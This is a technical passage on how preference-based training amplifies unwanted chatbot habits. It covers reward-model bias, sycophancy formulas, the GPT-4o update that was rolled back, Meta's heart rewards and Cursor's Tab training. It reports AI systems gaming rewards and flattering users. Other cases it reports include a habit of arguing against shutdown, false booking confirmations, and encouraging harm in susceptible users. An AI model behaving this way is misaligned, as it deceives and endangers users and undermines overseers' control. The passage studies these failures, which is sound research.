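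| Number of answers (N) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword in the selected answer | 45.4% | 65.0% | 81.6% | 93.6% | 97.2% |
| If selection looked only for the keyword | 45.4% | 70.2% | 91.1% | 99.2% | 100.0% |

The two rows are close, although the ranking instructions never mentioned the keyword.

The preference data show how this happened. They come from the main version of the experiment, in which the model linked quality and keyword mostly on some prompts, so that many pairs don't contain the keyword at all. As a check, 20 people picked the best and worst of four answers to about 1,000 prompts:

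| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | GPT-4.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | No keyword | 41.21% | 36.05% |
| No keyword | Keyword | 0.12% | 1.31% |
| Keyword | Keyword | 3.12% | 4.23% |
| No keyword | No keyword | 55.55% | 58.41% |

When only one answer in a pair had the keyword, GPT-4.1 chose that answer 99.7% of the time. But when the two answers had similar content, it preferred the one without the keyword in 79% of cases. The reward model trained on its rankings still gave the higher score to the answer with the keyword in 77% of these matched pairs. Reinforcement learning then raised the keyword's frequency from 19% to practically 100%, while the answers also improved by GPT-4.1's standards.

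The researchers repeated the experiment with nine other habits, including promoting Nike, praising militarism and arguing against being switched off. Best-of-N sampling made all nine more frequent.

Best-of-16 sampling raised the keyword's frequency from 11.0% to 33.2% when answers with the keyword were only slightly better than the others, but didn't raise it when they were about equally good.

The habit can also pass to a model that never had the link. Hahm and colleagues trained reward models on the preference data from the first experiment, then used them to train two ordinary models with reinforcement learning. By the time each model's answers were best, the share containing the keyword had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% in one model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. These increases are much smaller, but they matter because developers often reuse preference data. In a separate test, the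 researchers mixed pairs that favoured the keyword into ordinary preference data. When these pairs made up 5% of the data, that was enough to make best-of-N sampling favour the keyword about as strongly as the original data had.

Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between keyword and quality into their model, and they say it remains an open question whether such a link arises in normal training. Milder links do exist. For example, *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites figures showing that raters in public preference datasets choose the longer of two answers 56% to 63% of the time. But length may be part of what makes an answer good, so these figures don't show how much of the preference is a mistake.

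### Why an unbiased reward model doesn't stop it

Using a reward model trained on other data does not necessarily solve the problem. Hahm and colleagues tried four, and best-of-N sampling with each of them still made the keyword more common, even though all four usually gave the lower score to the answer with the keyword in matched pairs.

The scores from URM, one of the four, show why. In matched pairs, the keyword lowered the average score by about 1.6 points. But among the answers the model actually wrote, those with the keyword scored about 6.5 points higher on average because they were much better. Selection could only choose from these answers, and few of the good ones lacked the keyword.

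Even a perfect reward model would have this effect. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers contain the keyword, and 80% of those are good, compared with 20% of the rest. The reward model scores only quality and picks the better of two answers. There is a 75% chance that at least one is good, and 80% of good answers contain the keyword. Otherwise both are poor, and 20% of poor answers contain it. The keyword's frequency becomes

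0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65%

With more answers to choose from, the keyword's frequency among the chosen answers approaches 80%, its frequency among good answers. It can't go higher in this example unless the reward model also rewards the keyword itself.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula. Let g be 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 for one without it, and let U be the share of the chatbot's answers to the prompt that score no higher than this one. Best-of-N sampling changes the trait's frequency by

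N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where the covariance is over the chatbot's answers before selection. In the example, U is 1 for good answers and 0.5 for poor ones, and the formula gives 2 × 0.075 = 0.15, the rise from 50% to 65%.

Reinforcement learning works similarly. In the ideal case, it multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A lighter penalty for drifting from the starting model makes β larger. The trait's frequency then changes by Cov(g, e^(βr)) divided by the average of e^(βr). If training triples the weight of good answers relative to poor ones, the keyword's frequency again reaches 65%.

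Shapira and colleagues took prompts in which a user states a false belief. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. Best-of-N sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction, which subtracts just enough from the score of every answer with the trait to keep the trait's frequency constant. In the reinforcement learning example above, if a good answer scores 1 and a poor one 0, the deduction is 0.56 points. The keyword's frequency then stays at 50%, but the share of good answers rises from 50% to only 68%, compared with 75% without the correction. They prove that no other policy that keeps the trait's frequency constant is closer to the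 one ordinary training would produce. They haven't tested the correction in training, and it works only for a trait that engineers already know about and can detect reliably.

Hahm and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they tested three kinds of reward model designed to ignore irrelevant features. With two of them, the keyword appeared in at most 59% and 67% of answers during reinforcement learning, but the resulting models' answers beat the starting model's only 64% and 70% of the time. With the third, the win rate rose above 90%, but only after the keyword had appeared in 100% of answers.

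### Fresh comparisons in every round

As training changes a chatbot, its answers become less like those the reward model learned from, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. Developers therefore often collect comparisons of the current version's answers, called on-policy data, and retrain the reward model on them before training the chatbot again.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four such rounds with small models. A large reward model stood in for human raters, so they could check whether answers that scored higher on the small reward model also scored higher on the large one. In the first round, heavy training raised the scores from the small reward model while those from the large one collapsed. The gap narrowed with each round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some gap remained after the fourth.

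Two choices made a large difference. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample. Restarting the chatbot from its original version in every round was safest, because a chatbot that had learned to exploit an early reward model rarely recovered fully. The simulation can't show what happens if the raters are wrong, since it defines a good answer as one the large reward model scores highly.

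Hahm and colleagues ran five rounds on the model with the keyword, again combining all the data and restarting from the original model. The keyword spread rapidly in the first three rounds, more slowly in the fourth and much less in the fifth.

By the end of the first round, the best version used the keyword in nearly every answer, so about 97% of the pairs added in the second round had it in both answers. In the two-feature model, the score gap in such a pair depends only on a. The old pairs determine a + b, so the old and new pairs together determine b, much as a second controller supplied the missing equation in the industrial example. By the fifth round, 65% of all pairs had the keyword in both answers, and the share with it only in the chosen answer had fallen from 41% to 17%.

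However, the quality of the answers also improved more slowly in the fifth round. Hahm and colleagues attribute this to the strong link between quality and the keyword. Restarting from the original model probably contributes, because most of that model's good answers still contain the keyword. A reward model that no longer favours the keyword therefore has few good answers without it to reinforce. The new comparisons teach the reward model more about quality, but the raters making them almost never see a good answer without the keyword.

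### Changing the pairs or their weights

Engineers can also create the missing comparisons by rewriting answers so that only one feature changes. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) first used such pairs to test reward models. They exaggerated one of five features at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. On average across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges on 39.4% of pairs, and for jargon and vagueness the figure was more than half.

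The researchers then trained the reward models on rewritten answers. They took existing pairs in which neither answer had the feature, added it to the rejected answer and left the chosen one unchanged. In the two-feature model, the score gap in such a pair is a − b, and a − b and a + b together determine both weights. After this training, the reward models' average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, and their scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. The average gap between how often the reward models and people favoured the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points.

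But no rater judged the new training pairs. The method assumes that raters would still prefer the original chosen answer every time. This pushes a − b up and can make b negative, so that the reward model penalises a feature people don't mind or even like. This may have happened with lists. People often preferred them, and the reward models had already matched that preference fairly well, but after training, disagreement about lists rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. Disagreement about flattering answers also rose, from 40.6% to 44.4%. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend controlling the features of answers when collecting preferences, which would let raters decide whether a feature deserves a reward.

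Reweighting existing training pairs avoids the need for new ones. Wang and colleagues estimated how giving each pair more weight would change a reward model's errors on a benchmark, then calculated weights that should make it rely less on style. The benchmark has an "easy" part, in which the correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted, and a "hard" part, in which the incorrect answer is longer or more heavily formatted. After retraining with the new weights, accuracy on the hard part rose from 42.4%, worse than guessing, to 56.6%, while accuracy on the easy part fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, so the reward model relied less on style but hadn't become better at judging content.

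The new weights also made the reward model worse on some safety prompts that a chatbot should answer instead of refusing. Because each weight applies to one pair, Wang and colleagues could trace most of this decline to a small class of pairs, and they confirmed the cause by removing those pairs. A more detailed set of targets then raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered accuracy on a second benchmark by 4.3. Weights calculated for one model worked for a smaller and a larger model of the same family, and partly for a model of another family, which suggests that the weights reflect something about the data.

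Reweighting can't help if quality and habit occur together in every pair, because the reward model can then learn only the sum a + b, whatever the weights. These two remedies also don't change the chatbot's own answers. They can make the reward model more accurate, but the experiment with independent reward models showed that this isn't enough if the chatbot's good answers nearly always have the habit.

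### Encouraging the chatbot to try unusual answers

A chatbot normally explores only through small random variations in its answers. If good answers without the keyword make up 1% of its output, about 20 of 1,000 pairs of answers will contain at least one. If training raised their share to 10%, about 190 would.

One way to encourage such answers is to use the reward-biased likelihood that Kumar and Becker developed for controllers. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains how Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) adapted it in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*. Their method chooses the reward model r that maximises

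ℓ(r) + α·J*(r)

where ℓ measures how well r fits the comparisons, J* is the highest average reward, after the penalty for drift, that any policy could earn if r were correct, and α sets the strength of the optimism. When no new comparisons are possible, the method reverses the sign of the second term, so that it favours pessimistic reward models.

In the keyword example, if the score of a poor answer without the keyword is fixed at zero, all values with a + b = 2 fit the old pairs equally well, but they give different scores to the answers nobody has compared. With a = 3 and b = −1, a good answer without the keyword would score 3, and a good answer with it would score 2. With a = −1 and b = 3, a poor answer with the keyword would score 3. The optimistic term favours both of these reward models over a = b = 1. Whichever one training selects, the chatbot will write more of the untested answers,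 and raters will compare them. If raters split evenly between good answers with and without the keyword, b must be zero.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) builds a similar optimism into direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. The paper presents this as the first practical RLHF method with a proven limit on how many comparisons it needs. When a model explores only by chance, that number can grow exponentially as the penalty for drift gets lighter.

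The details of the bonus matter, though. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that adding J* in its plain form, with the usual penalty, has no effect at all on the chatbot. The reason is that comparisons leave the overall level of the scores open. If π is the best policy for a reward model, π₀ the starting policy and τ the weight of the penalty, then

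r = τ·log(π/π₀) + c

where c is the same for every answer to a prompt. Working out J* for this reward gives exactly c. Training can therefore raise the bonus as far as it likes by increasing c, which changes neither the predicted comparisons nor the policy. With several other penalties, the bonus favours answers that the starting model already gives often, which is the opposite of exploration.

Practical versions get around this. The method of Cen and colleagues, for example, fixes the level by reference to a set of ordinary answers. To raise J*, training then has to make those answers less likely, which leaves more probability for unusual ones. Li and colleagues propose a family of bonuses that reduce the probability of common answers directly. They compared the methods over three rounds, with a reward model in place of human raters. The table shows how often each trained model's answers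 beat those of the model it started from:

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without a bonus | 73.1% | 78.4% |
| Value-incentivised preference optimisation | 71.6% | 78.6% |
| Exploratory preference optimisation | 72.4% | 79.7% |
| Li and colleagues' three bonuses | 74.3–75.0% | 79.7–81.0% |

The gains are small, and on Llama the two earlier methods did worse than using no bonus. Standard measures of the variety of answers barely changed. None of these experiments tested whether exploration can separate quality from a habit linked to it.

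Exploration helped more in mathematics. Li and colleagues selected 12,000 problems that a model had failed to solve in two attempts and trained it on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. On three sets of test problems, the trained model solved an average of 57% within 16 attempts without an exploration bonus and 62% to 63% with one. A program checked the training solutions, so trying unusual ones took little effort. In conversation, a rater has to read each unusual answer, and many will be unusual only because they are bad.

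## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and training on users' ratings

Unlike paid raters, who judge whatever answers their employer sends them, a chatbot's users choose which replies to rate, usually in the middle of a conversation they care about. In April 2025, OpenAI used such ratings to train an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them whether or not they were right.

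The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week at the time. Users soon complained. In a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) recount that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. By OpenAI's own account, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

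### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

OpenAI explained the update in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April 2025 and at greater length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

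The cause is less well established. In its first statement, OpenAI said without qualification that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the second, it gave an "early assessment" that each change may have contributed. It believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither statement reports a test that removed one change at a time.

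Changes that are harmless separately can do harm together. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. If the thumbs signal gets a quarter of the total weight, the honest reply still wins, by 0.75 to 0.5. Suppose another change halves the honest reply's lead on the main signal. The honest reply would still win if that were the only change, but with the thumbs signal added, the flattering reply wins by 0.5 to 0.375.

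Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, are more definite. They report that OpenAI's teams found training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. But they also report that the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was sycophantic too. That version predates the new thumbs signal, so the signal can't be the whole cause. It more likely strengthened an existing tendency, which may have come partly from OpenAI's earlier use of ratings in other ways.

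### Why the tests didn't stop it

OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small group of users who got the new model liked it. According to four employees, these users were also more likely to come back daily.

The A/B tests were a weak check because they measured some of the same things that training had rewarded. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among the tests' metrics. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved.

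Only the people who tried the model by hand had doubts. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off", but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In either case, the company gave its users' approval more weight than its testers' impressions.

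Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception or a flawed personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to testing by hand, let volunteers try some models early and announce even small updates. In its first statement, OpenAI promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

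That last promise is harder to keep than it sounds, because the withdrawn version had also done well on how many users came back each day. People may return to a chatbot because it helps them or because it flatters them. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by year's end.

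### Who rates, and what a rating refers to

Users rate only a small and unusual part of their conversations with chatbots. Users of Meta's chatbot, for example, rarely give hearts, and the hearts they do give are concentrated in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing.

Suppose 1,000 people get a flattering reply that delights 200 of them and mildly annoys 800. If one in 20 of the delighted users and one in 400 of the annoyed users rate it, the log will contain ten thumbs-up and two thumbs-down, which is 83% approval for a reply that 80% of users disliked. A company can correct a recommender's click log because it knows how likely the recommender was to show each item. But users choose whether to rate a reply, so the company doesn't know the probabilities it would need to correct the ratings in the same way.

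It can find out by asking people at random, or by asking everyone. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a trial in which 11 participants were supposed to give feedback on every completed analysis. They submitted 96 responses over 111 conversations, and every participant's coverage was at least 67%. People who have agreed to take part in a study will tolerate such requests more readily than the general public.

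It is often unclear what a rating is about. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 popular products with generative AI and found that 32 collected feedback. When they tested a prototype with 13 eBay users, the participants disagreed about whether the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons rated the text just generated or the whole feature. Some participants who were asked to report something serious, such as harmful content, looked for another way to do it because they thought the buttons were just a simple vote.

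Nearly all of the 32 products asked for negative feedback, but fewer asked for positive feedback, or they asked for it in less detail. Developers therefore learn more about why answers fail than about why users like them. A thumbs-up for a correct answer looks the same in the log as one for an answer that compliments the user.

### What users can't judge at the time

Most people rate a reply before they know how acting on it will turn out. Someone who asks whether to confront a colleague can tell immediately whether the advice is pleasant to read, but will only learn later whether it was good.

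*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. People rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again, although it made them less inclined to act considerately towards others.

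There is similar evidence in ratings from real use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and academic researchers, looked for conversations with Claude that could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. Severe risks were rare, and the most common, that of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of ordinary conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up.

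This pattern in the ratings is a reason not to treat users' approval as evidence that they benefited. Most users who had acted on false beliefs the chatbot had validated still held those beliefs and expressed no regret. The pattern doesn't prove that users prefer to be misled, because each rating covered a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different reply.

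### When a new model changes who rates

Each new version can change the ratings that will train its successor. Sharma and colleagues found that risky conversations made up a growing share of rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. New Claude models had come out shortly before that rise, but the overall increase was gradual, and the researchers couldn't attribute it to any single cause. They suggest that a release may change who uses the chatbot, who leaves ratings and how users behave.

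A better model can produce such a trend by itself. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 ratings concern plain errors and 100 concern personal advice. If the next version makes half as many errors and receives half as many ratings about them, personal advice will rise from 10% of the ratings to 18%, even if people seek it just as they did before. If engineers then train on the new ratings, the preferences of people seeking personal advice will have nearly twice as much influence as before.

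A chatbot's manner can also change what users want and which users keep rating it. Someone who has grown used to praise may give a lower rating to an ordinary answer, and someone who dislikes the praise may stop using the chatbot. Both effects would make its current manner look more popular than it was when the engineers chose it.

### An experiment with simulated users

Months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested how much this kind of training could change a chatbot's behavior (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They took a small chat model that had already had safety training and trained it over several rounds on ratings from other language models, which played the users.

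In one task, the chatbot tried to book a trip and got an error message that the user couldn't see. Simulated users gave poor ratings to replies that mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another task, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use or violence, and the chatbot learned to encourage it. These changes appeared within a few rounds of training.

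The researchers repeated the second task with a mixture of users, since it was unrealistic to assume that everyone would reward such encouragement. Most users now rewarded sound advice. The rest rewarded encouragement, and their background notes included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in that group and gave the others appropriate advice.

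The small percentage of susceptible users offered no protection because a chatbot can reply differently to different people. In conversations that contain hints of susceptibility, encouragement usually earns the better rating, and training reinforces it there without changing the replies to anyone else. If the chatbot had to give everyone the same reply, encouragement would please two users in 100 and displease the other 98.

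The remedies they tried had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, even as much as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on public tests, which could have given developers false confidence. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some tasks. In the booking task it stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot then discouraged people from booking, which the filter often missed. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the harmful models, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were no different from before training.

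Williams and colleagues wrote the scenarios so that harmful replies would earn good ratings, and they call one of their four settings unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows the effect of training on such ratings, but not how often real users give them. Since then, the GPT-4o update has shown a milder version of the problem in a real product, and the Claude data suggest that some real users approve of risky replies. Neither is evidence that a deployed chatbot has learned to target susceptible people. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within two days because it was so widespread, but most would never see behaviour aimed at one person in 50.

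### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Meta's experiment is the best-documented case of training on real users' reactions. Han and colleagues compared three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight training gave to a predicted heart:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts, live test | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
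| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts. At one heart per thousand messages, that means about 1,000 hearts for the first version and 1,280 for the third. The larger gain is clearly more than chance. The smaller one could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%, and the range should probably be wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can send many.

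The farewells are an example of reward gaming, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart in the training data. In one of Meta's examples, the version with the smaller weight answered a greeting with a farewell. The version with the larger weight repeatedly said goodbye to a user who typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version that wasn't.

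The reward model also gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users rarely leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the data barely helped, so Meta relied on its separate safety score to compensate. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where it is perhaps hardest to tell a pleasing reply from a good one.

Meta had reasons for choosing hearts. New users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in their second week. But this may be confounding, since people who enjoy chatbots will probably both leave hearts and come back. The reward model's average scores also had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. But none of those versions had been trained directly to earn hearts, so the correlation is weak evidence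 of what happens once a chatbot is trained to raise the score.

Meta limited the gaming by choosing the smaller weight. Han and colleagues also suggest counting predicted hearts only when a reply already scores well for helpfulness, so that an unnecessary goodbye would receive no reward.

### The case for listening to users

Users still know things that nobody else does, because they bring real tasks and often find out whether an answer works. They also exposed the GPT-4o problem by complaining in their own words, after OpenAI's evaluations had missed it.

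Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tried to measure how much a user's objection helps a model improve an answer. They took 1,000 real conversations in which a user had objected to an answer, and asked two models to improve the answer with and without seeing the objection. The larger model fixed the problem 89% of the time with the objection and 70% without it. The smaller model fixed it 53% of the time with the objection and 26% without it.

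They then took the cases where only the revision made with the user's comment had fixed the problem, and asked a stronger AI model which revision was better. It chose the right one only 34% of the time for the larger model's answers and 54% for the smaller model's. If that holds generally, a company that replaces its users with AI judges will lose some of the most useful information.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. An AI model judged whether each revision had fixed the problem by checking it against the user's comment, which favours revisions written with access to that comment. On real conversations, its judgments agreed only weakly with a human's. The agreement was strong in a second experiment, in which the researchers planted errors in good answers. Feedback also helped there, raising the larger model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the smaller one's from 43% to 78%.

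Feedback also seems to help more when it comes from using the product. In *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (2026), researchers trained two models to build websites, using different kinds of criticism. Feedback from people who had used the sites gave modestly better results than criticism based on reading the code, a difference equivalent to winning 55% to 57% of head-to-head comparisons.

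### Better ways to collect and use ratings

Much feedback applies only to the user who gave it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Training on that comment could teach the model to give everyone vegan recipes. A filtering model classified only 47.9% of the comments as applying to all users, and a human who checked a sample agreed with 86% of its classifications.

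Another filter, used in *Learning through Discernment* (2026), removes unclear reactions. It first checks whether the user gave a clear verdict on the result, which excludes silence, sarcasm, hedging and thanks for the effort. A second question assigns a score only if the answer is yes. This filter would probably have removed many of Meta's friendly farewells, but it wouldn't remove sincere delight at being flattered, because that is a clear verdict.

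Asking users to choose between two replies, as paid raters do, deals with one kind of confounding, because the user's mood is the same for both replies. If a user is in a good mood and about to leave, and only one reply includes a goodbye, the choice shows whether the user likes the goodbye. But people who prefer flattery will still choose it.

Delayed ratings address that problem more directly. Liang, Hu and Liu (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that someone rating a reply immediately has to guess its consequences, and that the reply itself can distort the guess. In their method, evaluators see a plausible simulated outcome before rating the reply. In the booking example, they would see the traveller arrive at the airport without a ticket. Models trained this way did consistently better on truthfulness tests than models trained on immediate ratings. The theoretical argument holds even if the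 model being trained simulates the outcomes. Delay helps less when the harm stays hidden, as it did for the Claude users who went on believing what the chatbot had confirmed.

The feedback form can be improved. Frik and colleagues recommend visible thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons directly below the output, a label saying what is being rated, a short list of reasons, an optional text box, and a separate way to report serious problems. About half of their participants thought that a list of reasons would also help with positive feedback. Such a list could show whether a user found the answer accurate or liked its tone, which a thumbs-up alone can't do. *Feedback by Design* (2026) also studies why people seldom give detailed feedback, and uses interface aids to elicit it.

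Developers should test such methods on real users before relying on them. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) found that simulated feedback was denser and more usable than real feedback. In the simulated dataset, 97% of tasks came with feedback that was relevant, specific and actionable, and explained what had gone wrong.

### What the laboratories say they do

OpenAI has confirmed that it trains on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and also uses them to decide which models to release. Meta has described in detail an experiment in training on users' heart reactions. Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than others, which allowed Sharma and colleagues to study a year of them. They write that human feedback still plays a central role in training chatbots, alongside synthetic data based on written principles. Google and Microsoft also tell users that feedback helps improve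 and monitor their products. Cursor relies mainly on what programmers do with its model's output, so it doesn't have to wait for them to submit ratings.

These accounts rarely cover how much weight ratings get, and the products contain even less information for users. In most of the products that Frik and colleagues examined, nothing indicated whether a rating would help train the model for everyone, who would see it, or how much of the conversation the company would keep with it.

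## Cursor's coding models, retrained every few hours on live use

Programmers react to AI-written code by keeping, rewriting or deleting it, even when no one asks them to rate it. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has described training two models on these reactions. Tab predicts the programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Composer is an agent that takes a request in words, reads files, runs commands and changes the code itself.

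Nearly everything known about how Cursor's coding models are trained comes from the company. SpaceX bought Cursor for $60 billion in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the product is now called Grok Build.

### When a suggestion is worth showing

Cursor's Tab model runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, more than 400 million times a day. Often nobody could guess what the programmer will do next, and a wrong suggestion is distracting. GitHub Copilot used to score each suggestion with a separate model and skip any that scored below 15%. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how Cursor trained Tab itself to decide when not to make a suggestion.

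Their illustration gives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer would accept with probability p, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive exactly when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward will show suggestions above that threshold and nothing below it. To set a different threshold c, engineers would use rewards of 1 − c and −c. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

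The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but had fewer unwanted ones to ignore. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, which is only a guess, rejections fell from 70 to 49 for every 100 suggestions the old model made.

A reward per acceptance favours small, obvious suggestions. Three accepted one-line suggestions would earn 2.25, while one accepted three-line suggestion would earn only 0.75. GitHub reports in *The road to better completions* that it originally optimised Copilot for acceptance rate, then realised this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code. An early version trained by reinforcement learning instead padded its code with comments.

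### What silence hides

When Tab doesn't show a suggestion, there is no record of whether the programmer would have accepted it. The bail courts have the same selective-labels problem. Pessimistic mistakes again last longest, because when the model wrongly predicts that a suggestion would be rejected, it doesn't show the suggestion and so gets no feedback to correct the prediction.

Suppose programmers working on one kind of file would accept 60% of Tab's suggestions, but Tab makes one only 1% of the time. In 10,000 opportunities, it makes 100 suggestions and earns a total reward of 35, when suggesting every time would have earned 3,500. Those 100 suggestions train the model to suggest more often, but slowly, much as a cautious controller learns slowly once it has nearly turned itself off. Tab handles 400 million requests a day, so 1% still provides plenty of data on common situations. Mistakes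 are most likely to last in rare situations, or where the chance of a suggestion has dropped to almost zero.

But an editor can record what programmers go on to write. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent uses this for code completion. The system records the text on either side of the cursor, waits until the programmer has moved on, and takes the code that is now between those two pieces of text. A language model trims this code to the piece the programmer needed first, and the completion model trains on the result. In production, the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

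Training on the final code supplies a good answer even when the model offered a bad one or none. It doesn't show whether the programmer would have accepted a different good answer. The final code may also contain the model's own suggestion, so if a programmer accepts a mediocre suggestion and leaves it in, it becomes a training target.

Copilot's next-edit model began with data less exposed to that loop. GitHub recorded volunteers' editing sessions and later added more examples where the right action was to suggest nothing. It then used reinforcement learning, with a large reasoning model grading the suggestions instead of live user reactions. In an A/B test of one release, suggestions appeared 24.5% less often and the acceptance rate rose by 26.5%. Tab's figures are very similar, so live training can't be necessary to make a model suggest less often and more accurately.

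### Why the data have to come from the current model

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient, which changes the model's parameters in the direction that raises its average reward fastest. In a given situation, let π(a) be the probability that the model takes action a, and R(a) the average reward for that action. The overall average is the sum of π(a)R(a), and its gradient is

Σ R(a)·∇π(a) = Σ π(a)·R(a)·∇log π(a)

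because ∇log π(a) is ∇π(a)/π(a). The right-hand side is an average over the model's own actions, so engineers can estimate it from a log. They multiply each reward by ∇log π(a) and take the mean. The estimate is unbiased, and nobody needs a formula for how programmers react.

It is unbiased only if the actions in the log occur as often as the current model would choose them. Suppose Tab has two possible suggestions for some situation, and programmers accept A 50% of the time and B 40%. Their average rewards are 0.25 and 0.15. The current model shows each half the time. For the parameter that makes A more likely at B's expense, ∇log π is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so the gradient is

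0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.025

and training correctly makes A more common. Now suppose the log comes from an older version that showed A only 20% of the time:

0.2 × 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.15 × 0.5 = −0.035

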